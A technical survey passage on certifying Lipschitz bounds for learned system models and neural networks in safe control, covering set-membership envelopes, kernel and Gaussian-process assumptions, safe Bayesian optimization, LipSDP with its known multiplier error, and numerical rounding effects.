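Data become much more informative once the form of the equations is known. Suppose a pendulum at an angle of 1 radian loses 0.42 radians per second of angular velocity in one step, with a total error of at most 0.02 from measurement and from the simple equations. Then 0.05 · k · sin(1) lies between 0.40 and 0.44, so k lies between 9.5 and 10.5. The bound for the exact motion falls from 1.38 to 1.33. Because the same k applies at every angle, this measurement also limits the slope at the upright position, where nobody has taken data. The hidden bump from the earlier sections is impossible, since no value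 of k produces one.

*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) does this for systems whose equations are linear in the unknown parameters. At each time step, it computes which parameter values agree with the measurements. Because the measured state also enters nonlinear terms, the method carries the measurement error through them using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. This makes the parameter set larger, but according to the paper, a set computed without accounting for the error in this way can exclude values it should contain.

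Such sets require bounded noise. For unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set that contains the true parameters with high probability after a finite number of samples. A Lipschitz bound calculated from that set holds with the same probability.

Physical knowledge helps most when the proof requires the Lipschitz constant of f − g. Let f₀ be the pendulum model with k = 9.81, and suppose the true k is between 8 and 12. In the one-step equations, the derivative of f − f₀ has one nonzero entry, whose magnitude is at most 0.05 × 2.19 ≈ 0.11. Adding the separate constants of f and f₀ would give a bound of 2.65. If the learned model g is f₀ plus a neural network correction, the constant of f − g is at most 0.11 plus a bound on the network's constant. Bounds for networks are the subject of the next section.

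### Envelopes from a slope bound and a noise bound

When the equations are too uncertain to use directly, a bound on the slope can still limit f between samples. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, assume only a bound L on the gradient norm and a limit v on the noise. Their function predicts one output y from a vector w of past outputs and inputs, so it can represent delays. Each sample (wᵢ, yᵢ) restricts f everywhere, and the restrictions combine to

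upper(w) = min over i of [yᵢ + v + L · ‖w − wᵢ‖]
lower(w) = max over i of [yᵢ − v − L · ‖w − wᵢ‖].

If both assumptions are true, f is certain to lie between these envelopes at every w, not just highly likely to. Milanese and Novara prove that no tighter envelopes follow from the same information. The midpoint between the envelopes minimizes the worst-case error in estimating f, and that error is at most half the gap between them. Kinky inference also uses this midpoint as its prediction.

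For example, let f be the sine function, with L = 1 and v = 0.1, and suppose the measurements are 0.05 at w = 0 and 0.80 at w = 1. At w = 0.5, the upper envelope is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65 and the lower envelope is 0.80 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.20. The true value, 0.48, lies between them.

If L is below 0.55 in this example, the envelopes cross, so L or v must be too low. Milanese and Novara call assumptions "validated" when at least one function is consistent with them and the data, but they stress that future data may contradict the assumptions. With L = 0.6, the assumptions pass this test, but the envelopes at w = 0.5 are 0.40 and 0.45, which exclude the true value. The smallest L that passes is essentially the corrected largest slope from the section on observed slopes, which is a lower bound on the constant.

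Milanese and Novara's suggested procedure therefore weakens the guarantee. They recommend fitting a rough model, setting L to about its largest gradient, and choosing part of the noise limit so that the final model simulates held-out data well. These choices are sensible for getting an accurate model, but the envelopes are certain only if L and v are high enough, which a fitted model can't establish.

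*Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) estimates both L and the noise limit v from data. After estimating L, it finds the smallest v for which the envelopes don't cross at the data, then multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. An L that is too low then no longer causes a contradiction, because v increases to compensate. In the sine example, L = 0.3 causes no contradiction if v is at least 0.225. With v raised by another 10%, the envelopes at w = 0.5 are about 0.40 and 0.45, so they again exclude the true value.

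If L is far too high, the envelopes remain valid but become uninformative. The nearest sample then determines both envelopes, and their midpoint is that sample's measured value. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) describes this effect; a k-NN regressor predicts from the nearest neighbours.

More data can narrow the envelopes if L is high enough. In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove that, for the same method, the midpoint converges to f everywhere on a bounded domain as the samples fill it. Their proof requires independent noise that sometimes comes close to both of its limits. An error near −v pulls the upper envelope down almost to f, and one near +v pushes the lower envelope up. The rate of convergence depends on how often such errors occur.

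Milanese and Novara also apply the envelopes to the difference between f and a fitted model, then add the model back. This can tighten the envelopes, but someone still has to justify a slope bound for the difference.

### A bound on the norm in a kernel space

Many learning-based controllers instead assume, as described earlier, that the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space is at most some known B. Functions in this space are built from weighted sums of a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are, and the norm increases with a function's size and roughness.

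The assumption implies a bound on the slope, because every function with norm at most B satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

For the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), the square root is at most ‖x − x′‖/ℓ, so B/ℓ is a Lipschitz bound. With B = 2 and a length scale ℓ of 0.5, the bound is 4. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the general inequality in place of a separate Lipschitz constant.

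A function with a finite Lipschitz constant need not have a finite kernel norm. For example, the space of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, which have derivatives of every order. A tent-shaped bump has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is not differentiable at its peak, so it has no finite norm in this space.

In return, the kernel assumption gives a confidence interval at each point. The interval extends β standard deviations to either side of the predicted mean, where β is B plus a term that depends on the noise, the data and the chosen confidence. The noise does not have to be bounded and can be Gaussian. But if B is too low, the stated confidence no longer applies.

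### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process prior treats f as a random function. It assigns a joint normal distribution to the values of f at any finite set of points, and the kernel determines how strongly those values are correlated. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) uses this prior to derive a Lipschitz constant for f that holds with a chosen probability.

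The proof uses the fact that each partial derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that can be calculated from the original one. It bounds the largest value each derivative is likely to reach in the region, then combines the bounds for all inputs. For a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale 1, on an interval of length 1, the slope at any single point has a standard deviation of 1, but the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 38 for a probability of 0.99. About 34.5 of this comes from a general bound on the average maximum, and raising the probability to 0.9999 adds only 1.2.

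Lederer and colleagues found that the constant in their simulation was similarly loose, at 10 to 100 times too high. They argue that this hardly matters for their method, because the error bound uses the constant only to extend a probability statement from an imaginary grid to the points in between. The grid points need no measurements, so the grid can be as fine as the proof requires.

Their example used a grid spacing of 10⁻⁸. For a square with sides of length 10 and a confidence of 0.99, the error interval extends about 9.6 standard deviations from the prediction, plus a small term for the gaps between grid points. A Lipschitz constant 100 times larger requires a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰, which widens the interval to only 10.5 standard deviations. By contrast, the same increase makes the distance term 100 times larger in the margin based on the nearest data point. *Uniform Error and Posterior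 Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) and *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (2023) use this probabilistic constant in the same way.

However, the probability applies to functions drawn from the prior, whereas a real machine has one fixed f. The result is useful only if the prior gives realistic weight to functions as steep as f. Lederer and colleagues fitted the kernel's parameters to the training data in their simulation. If an engineer does this with samples that miss a steep region, the fitted prior will favour smooth functions, and the derived constant may be too low for the same reason that the largest observed slope may be.

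### Which assumption can an engineer justify?

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that an engineer can justify a slope bound much more easily than a bound on a kernel norm. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by testing settings one at a time and is meant to try only those whose performance stays above a safety threshold. Its guarantee requires a bound B on the kernel norm from the first trial, so an engineer can't wait for a failure to adjust B.

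They review the known formulas for the kernel norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. Some formulas express the norm as a limit of calculations on finitely many points, but those calculations generally give lower bounds. Others describe it as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a value for B. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can tell what counts as large, and the resulting intervals may be so wide that the algorithm stops exploring.

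A slope bound, by contrast, limits how much the output can change when an input changes, which engineers already study as sensitivity. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, an algorithm that determines which settings are safe using only a slope bound L and a noise limit E. After measuring a performance y at one setting, it allows another setting at distance d if y − E − L · d is at least the safety threshold. With y = 5, E = 0.2, L = 4 and a threshold of 3, settings up to 0.45 away are allowed. This test uses the lower envelope again, and its guarantee is deterministic. A Gaussian process still selects which safe setting to try next, but an error in it can't make an unsafe setting pass the test.

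Tokmak and colleagues reply that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are unknown too, and that estimating the constant is "similarly nontrivial". They instead estimate the kernel norm from data. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise and discards up to almost 80 with the largest norms. The largest remaining norm becomes the bound B, unless an earlier estimate was higher. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%.

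In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two. The theorem assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is fixed in practice, so this assumption amounts to a prior on f. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernels, so the test is a good check of the statistics but not of whether a real machine resembles such functions.

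Tokmak and colleagues are right about estimation from data. The previous two sections gave no way to bound a slope from samples alone, and the kernel method also needs an assumption about f that the samples can't confirm. Fiedler and colleagues, however, claim that L can come from other knowledge, as it does for the pendulum. They reject estimating it from trials when safety requirements are hard, because the trials would themselves have to be safe. Lederer and colleagues also note that simplified physical models often provide Lipschitz bounds for control systems.

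In the SafeOpt test they describe in most detail, Fiedler and colleagues knew the function, so they set L by calculating its steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. Their experiments therefore don't settle whether users can supply L in practice. The experiments do show that SafeOpt can violate its safety threshold when B is too low. A later section compares this with the effect of a wrong Lipschitz constant.

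The answer also depends on which function's Lipschitz constant the proof needs. SafeOpt and LoSBO work with a machine's performance as a function of its controller settings, which can be very steep even when the dynamics are simple. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose next state is a times its current state. The state decays to zero if a is slightly below 1 and diverges if a is slightly above. Starting from 1, the state after 1,000 steps is a¹⁰⁰⁰, whose slope with respect to a is 1,000 at a = 1 and about 21 million at a = 1.01. A slope bound on long-run performance is therefore hard to justify near instability, but the Lipschitz constant of the one-step dynamics is |a|, which physical knowledge can often bound.

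## Certifying an upper bound for a neural network

In the pendulum example, the constant of f − g is at most 0.11 plus the constant of the network that corrects the physics model. The engineer knows the network's weights and activation functions exactly, and these determine its output everywhere, even far from any data. A computer can therefore prove an upper bound on the network's constant. If that bound is 0.05, the constant of f − g is at most 0.16.

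*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of its control network with LipSDP, a family of semidefinite programs that use the network's weights. The building's heat dynamics come from a complex simulator, so the paper estimates their constant from data, as the largest slope observed between recorded steps that start from similar states. A guarantee that uses both constants is only as reliable as this estimate.

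### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A network with two hidden layers computes

g(z) = W₂ φ(W₁ φ(W₀z + b₀) + b₁) + b₂,

where z contains the state and the command, the matrices W hold the weights, and the vectors b hold constant offsets called biases. The function φ applies an activation function to each hidden unit. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

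By the chain rule, the derivative of g at z is the matrix

J(z) = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that contain the slope of each unit's activation function at z. These slopes are 0 or 1 for ReLU and between 0 and 1 for tanh, so neither matrix can lengthen a vector. The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. Therefore

‖J(z)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖ for every z.

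The product of the layer norms is a Lipschitz bound on g for all inputs, even though ReLU has no derivative at zero. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, cite Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. The function's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the derivative where the derivative exists. Three layers with a norm of 2 each give a bound of 8.

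*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the "trivial bound". As Scaman and Virmaux explain, it equals the true constant only if the activation slopes turn the direction that one layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. The slopes can only shrink individual components of a vector, so this rarely happens.

The bound must also include any scaling of the data. If the software divides a position by 0.1 before it enters the network and multiplies the output by 0.5, a network with a constant of 1 becomes a model with a constant of 5. If a proof uses only the constant with respect to the state, as in the n-step prediction, the bound can leave out the columns of W₀ that multiply the command. When the command is fixed, those columns only shift the biases, which don't appear in the bound.

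### Computing the exact constant

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either active, with a slope of 1, or inactive, with a slope of 0. Fifty hidden units have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible activity patterns. The network is linear wherever the pattern stays the same, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of J over all patterns that some input produces.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that even with one hidden layer, deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result from Euclidean distance to other norms. It also reports that with two hidden layers, approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, because the approximation would have to distinguish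 networks whose output never changes, which have a constant of zero, from all others. Therefore, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, any polynomial-time method that always gives a valid upper bound must overestimate the constant by an arbitrarily large factor for some networks.

These results concern the worst case, and small networks may be easier. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, mention an exact method for the 1-norm and the maximum norm that uses mixed-integer programming to search over combinations of active and inactive units. For networks with at most about five inputs, Scaman and Virmaux search a grid of inputs for the steepest slope, which gives a useful baseline but only an estimate.

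### From activation slopes to a matrix inequality

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP to get a tighter bound without checking every pattern. Consider a network with one hidden layer, g(z) = W₁ φ(W₀z + b₀) + b₁, and any two inputs. Let p be the difference between the inputs, a the difference between the values entering the hidden units, and q the difference between the values leaving them. The biases cancel, so a = W₀p and the output of g changes by W₁q.

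The slope between any two points on the activation curve is between 0 and 1. For each unit i, qᵢ is therefore between 0 and aᵢ, which means that qᵢ and aᵢ − qᵢ never have opposite signs:

qᵢ (aᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiplying each of these inequalities by 2tᵢ, where tᵢ is any non-negative number, and adding them up gives

2qᵀT(W₀p − q) ≥ 0.

T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers tᵢ. The goal is to prove that ‖W₁q‖² ≤ L²‖p‖². To do so, look for a T and an L such that

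‖W₁q‖² − L²‖p‖² + 2qᵀT(W₀p − q) ≤ 0 for all vectors p and q.

When p and q come from the network, the last term is zero or positive. The first two terms must then add up to zero or less, which is the Lipschitz condition. Control engineers call this way of combining quadratic inequalities the S-procedure.

The left side is a quadratic expression in p and q. It is never positive if the matrix with block rows

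(−L²I, W₀ᵀT) and (TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T)

has no positive eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. Every entry is linear in L² and the multipliers, so a solver can treat L² as one unknown and minimise it. This is a semidefinite program, and because it is convex, its best solution is a global minimum. The square root of the minimum is the LipSDP bound. It never exceeds the norm product, because setting every tᵢ to ‖W₁‖² and L to ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖ satisfies the condition.

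With m hidden layers, let q₀ be the difference between the inputs and qₖ the difference between the outputs of hidden layer k. Each hidden layer adds its own slope term with its own diagonal matrix Tₖ:

‖Wₘqₘ‖² − L²‖q₀‖² + 2 Σₖ qₖᵀTₖ(Wₖ₋₁qₖ₋₁ − qₖ) ≤ 0 for all q₀, …, qₘ,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. This is again a condition on the eigenvalues of one matrix, which now has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Solving for all layers together takes into account how well their stretching directions line up, which the norm product ignores. The matrix becomes too large for big networks. Fazlyab and colleagues then split the network into parts and multiply the bounds of the parts, which is still valid but usually less tight.

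### Two networks worked by hand

Two small networks show what LipSDP gains over the norm product and what it misses. Let the ramp network be

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1).

The network's input weights are both 1, and its output weights are 1 and −1. Its output is 0 up to x = −1, falls with slope −1 until x = 0, and stays at −1 for larger x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each weight matrix has a norm of √2, so the norm product is 2.

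For LipSDP, set both multipliers to 1 and L to 1. Both hidden units receive the same change p, and the left side of the condition becomes

(q₁ − q₂)² − p² + 2q₁(p − q₁) + 2q₂(p − q₂) = −(p − q₁ − q₂)².

This is never positive, so 1 is a Lipschitz bound and equals the true constant. The norm product allows for the two units' changes adding up, but the output weights subtract one from the other. Both changes are between 0 and p, so their difference can't be larger than p.

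Now let the identity network be

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Its output equals x, so its constant is also 1, and the norm product is again 2. The changes that enter the hidden units are p and −p. With both multipliers and L set to 2, the left side is

(q₁ − q₂)² − 4p² + 4q₁(p − q₁) + 4q₂(−p − q₂) = −(2p − q₁ + q₂)² − 2(q₁ + q₂)²,

which proves a bound of 2. LipSDP can't give a smaller one. The values q₁ = p and q₂ = −p satisfy both slope conditions, and they change the output by 2p.

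Those values require both units to be active, but x and −x are never positive at the same time. The SDP treats the two slopes as independent, so it allows this impossible combination. Which units can be active together depends on the biases, and these cancelled in the first step of the derivation. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weights as the identity network, but both of its units are active between −1 and 1, where its slope is 2. Any valid bound that uses only the weights must therefore be at least 2 for both networks.

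The norm of the multiplied weight matrices, ‖W₁W₀‖, is commonly used for comparison, but it isn't always a lower bound on the true constant. For the identity network it is 2, twice the true constant. Fazlyab and colleagues call this norm a "naive lower bound" and conclude that the true constants of their test networks are close to it. The norm is the slope the network would have if every unit were active, so a LipSDP bound close to it may still be well above the true constant.

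### An error in the original multipliers

LipSDP has three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per hidden unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of units. The extra multipliers can only lower the minimum, so Fazlyab and colleagues present LipSDP-Network as the most accurate version, but it can return a number below the true constant.

For each pair of units i and j, LipSDP-Network assumes that

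(qᵢ − qⱼ)((aᵢ − aⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disprove this with two ReLUs. The input of one rises by 1.5, from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at 0. The input of the other rises by 1, from 0 to 1, and its output also rises by 1. The left side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The matrix form doubles this expression, which gives −3. The paper prints −2, but the value is negative either way.

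In the ramp network, both units always receive the same change, so a₁ − a₂ is zero and the assumption becomes −(q₁ − q₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if q₁ and q₂ are equal, which would mean the output never changes. With a multiplier of 1 on the pair and 0 on the individual units, the matrix condition is satisfied for every L above zero. LipSDP-Network therefore wrongly certifies that the function is constant, although it falls from 0 to −1. Pauli and colleagues report the same failure for two tanh units that closely approximate a cosine.

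The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 1 in the original paper. Fazlyab and colleagues first prove a similar inequality for the values of one function at several points. This is correct because the points all lie on the same curve. They then apply the inequality to changes in the units' outputs, each measured from that unit's current position. Units at different positions follow differently shifted curves, so an inequality for a single function does not cover them. At x = −1, for example, one unit of the ramp network is on the flat part of its ReLU while the other is about to rise.

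LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain sound because they use a diagonal T, as in the derivation above, so their slope conditions never compare two units. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for this case. The original paper's comparison with other methods, on networks that classify handwritten digits, used these two versions, so the error does not affect it.

Much of the later literature adopts the correction. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) says that the original authors "wrongly proposed full matrices" as multipliers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) requires diagonal multipliers, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) chooses diagonal multipliers explicitly to avoid the counterexamples.

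But the faulty multipliers still appear in later work. Xue and colleagues built a faster version of LipSDP that also couples nearby units, and tested it with coupling ranges from 0 to 6. According to a footnote added after publication, only a range of 0 gives a valid bound in general. The error does not affect their method for speeding up the computation. The LipSDP paper has since been amended, according to the same footnote, but the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the original Lemma 1 for its set of multipliers.

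Coupled terms can be valid in other settings. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) uses them to bound how far a network's output can move from its value at one fixed input. Its terms compare the values of different units at a single input, which is the case the original argument covers.

A user can test an implementation by running it on the ramp network. A sound version returns 1, while one with the faulty pair terms returns a number close to zero.

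### Solver tolerance and rounding

Even when the theorem is correct, the bound is invalid if the computed numbers don't quite satisfy the theorem's condition. Solvers stop when their answer is within a chosen tolerance, which Xue and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶. At the exact optimum, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is zero, since otherwise a smaller L would also work. A small numerical error can therefore make that eigenvalue positive, which breaks the proof.

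An engineer can repair this by raising the bound slightly. First, replace any negative multipliers with zero. Then let δ be the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, if it is positive. For one hidden layer, this means that

‖W₁q‖² ≤ L²‖p‖² + δ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

Since ‖q‖ is at most ‖W₀‖ · ‖p‖, a valid Lipschitz bound is

√(L² + δ(1 + ‖W₀‖²)).

For the ramp network with δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 1.0000015. The correction can be much larger for deep networks, because the differences can grow at every layer. If a network has ten hidden layers and the weight matrix feeding each one has norm 3, δ = 10⁻⁶ adds about 3,900 to L², which raises a bound of 100 to 118. Computing δ also involves rounding, so a strict proof needs an upper limit on δ, for example from interval arithmetic.

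The norm product has a similar weakness, because the spectral norms in it can be underestimated. Scaman and Virmaux compute them with the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. If the method stops before then, the computed norm is too low. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1.9, and the starting vector is an equal mix of both. After five rounds, the method returns about 1.974 instead of 2. With five such layers, the product is about 6% too low. For small matrices, a full singular value decomposition avoids this problem, apart from rounding.

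Scaman and Virmaux also propose a tighter method, SeqLip, which maximises over the activation slopes separately for each pair of neighbouring layers. For wide layers they replace the exact maximisation with a greedy search. The result of the search was within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could check, but the search may stop below the maximum, so its output is an estimate.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding errors can make even a simple certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with one input and two outputs, whose weights are tiny numbers of opposite sign. Because of rounding, an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 for the difference between the outputs. The new certifier, which has a machine-checked proof of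 correctness, returns about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

The network itself also rounds its results when it runs, whereas the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. For example, x + 99 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, but numbers near 100 are 2⁻¹⁷ apart. Two neighbouring inputs between 1 and 2 can therefore produce outputs that are 64 times as far apart. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) finds that Lipschitz bounds are not usually loose enough to absorb such errors, and gives counterexamples against a formally verified certifier.

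A safety filter can account for this by adding a separate term for rounding error. If rounding changes each output by at most η, two computed outputs differ by at most L times the input distance plus 2η. In 32-bit arithmetic, η is often negligible compared with the error margin ε. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some hardware uses for speed, numbers near 100 can be 0.0625 apart, so storing a single output can introduce an error of about 0.03. The certificate should also be computed from the weights that run on the robot, since compressing a network after certification changes its weights.

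### Which activations and layers the method covers

LipSDP needs a range of slopes for each activation function. For slopes between α and β, the condition for each unit becomes

(qᵢ − αaᵢ)(βaᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0,

and the rest of the derivation is the same. The table gives ranges for common functions, rounded outwards where necessary.

| Activation function | Smallest slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
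| ReLU, tanh | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 for negative inputs | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swish | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| GELU | −0.13 | 1.13 |

A slope range that is too wide keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. Fazlyab and colleagues use slopes from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, while Pauli and colleagues give the tighter upper limit of 1/4. With three hidden layers of sigmoid units, the wider range makes the bound 64 times larger.

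A slope range that is too narrow invalidates the bound. Swish and GELU both slope downwards over part of their input range, although Fazlyab and colleagues write that all activation functions used in deep learning have slopes of at least zero. Their steepest slopes also exceed 1. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) derives the Lipschitz constants of both functions. Treating GELU like ReLU in a norm product leaves out a factor of up to 1.13 per hidden layer, or about 1.6 for four hidden layers. The slope condition allows a negative α, so LipSDP can cover these functions if the user enters the right range.

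Some activation functions act on several units together. MaxMin takes two values and returns the larger one followed by the smaller one. It never shrinks the length of a gradient, which makes it popular for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way, and Householder activations reflect a group of values across a plane when the group lies on one side of it. All three have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but they can't be described by giving a range of slopes for each unit separately.

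An engineer can rewrite MaxMin with two ReLUs, which receive x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives a bound of √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1. As in the identity network, the bound is loose because the SDP allows both ReLUs to have slope 1 at the same time, even though they are never active together.

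The 2024 paper replaces the slope condition with two facts about sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. If a MaxMin pair receives x and −x, and the output adds the two sorted values, the result is always zero. The norm product gives a bound of 2, but the new condition gives 0 because it accounts for the unchanged sum. The paper derives a similar condition for Householder activations. It also derives bounds for input distances measured in the maximum norm, whereas the original LipSDP uses Euclidean distance.

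Convolutional layers are linear, so Fazlyab and colleagues suggest writing them as large weight matrices. The 2022 paper on one-dimensional convolutions instead uses the layers' repeating structure, so its bound holds for inputs of any length. It also covers average and max pooling. A trained batch normalisation layer only scales and shifts its inputs, so an engineer can merge it into the neighbouring weights.

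Models of dynamics often have a skip connection, because many networks predict the change in the state instead of the next state. Take g(x) = x − 0.5 tanh(x), whose slope is between 0.5 and 1. Bounding the two parts separately gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, state the LipSDP condition for the sum as a whole. With L = 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, it is

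(p − 0.5q)² − p² + q(p − q) = −0.75q² ≤ 0,

which proves a bound of 1. Over a 20-step prediction, the error margin is then 20ε, compared with about 6,650ε for a constant of 1.5.

Layers that multiply parts of their input by each other, such as the attention layers in transformers, generally have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because their slope grows with the size of the input. The same is true of models that multiply the command by a function of the state. For both, an engineer has to prove a local bound for a stated range of states and commands.

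## How loose certified bounds are and how to tighten them

A certified bound for a network can be many times larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, and the resulting margin may be so wide that the filter rejects almost every command.

### Measured gaps and computing times

Nobody knows the true Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers judge how loose an upper bound is by comparing it with other upper bounds or with the steepest slope found by sampling. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that the norm product and the faster bound ECLipsE-Fast each correspond to a particular choice of multipliers in the LipSDP condition. LipSDP searches for the best choice, so its bound is never looser than either.

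In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues compared the norm product with LipLT, a fast method explained below, on image classifiers. Each bound in the table limits how fast the difference between two class scores can change.

| Image data set | Layers | Norm product | LipLT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23 | 6.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60 | 34 |

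The training procedure penalised large LipLT bounds, so the ratios may be smaller for ordinary networks.

A bound can also be tighter if it covers only the outputs the proof needs. The figures in the table come from one bound on all the scores together. When Fazlyab and colleagues bounded the difference between each pair of scores directly, the average LipLT bound for the MNIST network fell from 420 to 64. Similarly, if a safety filter's constraint limits only a cart's position, the proof needs only the Lipschitz constant of that output. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) derive certificates for any chosen set of inputs and outputs, and suggest them for control systems whose outputs are different physical quantities.

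Sampled slopes show that a bound can be high because the true constant is high. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the winning class's lead over its closest rival for an ordinary 56-layer image classifier. The lead falls from 10.2 to zero over a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146, so no valid bound for that lead can be lower. On very small regions, the gap between the bound and the true constant nearly closes. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their local bounds approach the norm of the derivative at the region's centre, which is a lower bound on the local constant.

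Computing time used to be the main obstacle to tighter bounds. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds to run LipSDP-Neuron on one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000 units. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 units multiplied the time by nine. They also bounded a network with 50,000 hidden units in 500 layers in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer parts and multiplying the parts' bounds. Xue and colleagues computed the norm product in less than 0.1 seconds for each of 50 networks with up to 50 layers.

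A model of a robot's dynamics may have only a few hundred hidden units, and the full LipSDP takes seconds at that size. Faster methods matter when the engineer uses the bound during training, retrains the model often, or needs a separate bound for each of thousands of regions.

### What looseness costs a safety filter

The pendulum's one-step equations have a Lipschitz bound of 1.36 if gravity divided by length may be as high as 12. Suppose the learned model g has a certified bound of 1.4. The sum rule that Luo and colleagues prove then limits the constant of f − g to 2.76. With an error of 0.02 at the nearest data point and a distance of 0.3, the margin is

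0.02 + 2.76 × 0.3 ≈ 0.85.

If the constant of the error itself is 0.1, a margin of 0.05 would be enough.

A better certificate for g hardly changes this. If the true constant of g is 1.3, even an exact method leaves a margin of 0.82. Most of the excess comes from adding the two constants, which ignores that f and g rise and fall together. The model must have slope to follow the true system, but the sum counts that slope as possible error. A model that predicts the same next state everywhere gives the smallest sum, 1.36, because its constant is zero, but its error at the data is very large.

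Reducing the margin by collecting more data takes many more samples. With a constant of 2.76, a margin of 0.05 would require the nearest data point to be about 0.011 away instead of 0.3. For a pendulum with a motor, the input has three components (angle, angular velocity and torque), so the engineer would need about 21,000 times as many samples.

Tightening the bound on g's Lipschitz constant helps more when the filter uses that bound to limit prediction error many steps ahead. Over 20 steps, the worst-case error grows to about 2,090 times the one-step error with a Lipschitz bound of 1.4, but 630 times with a bound of 1.3.

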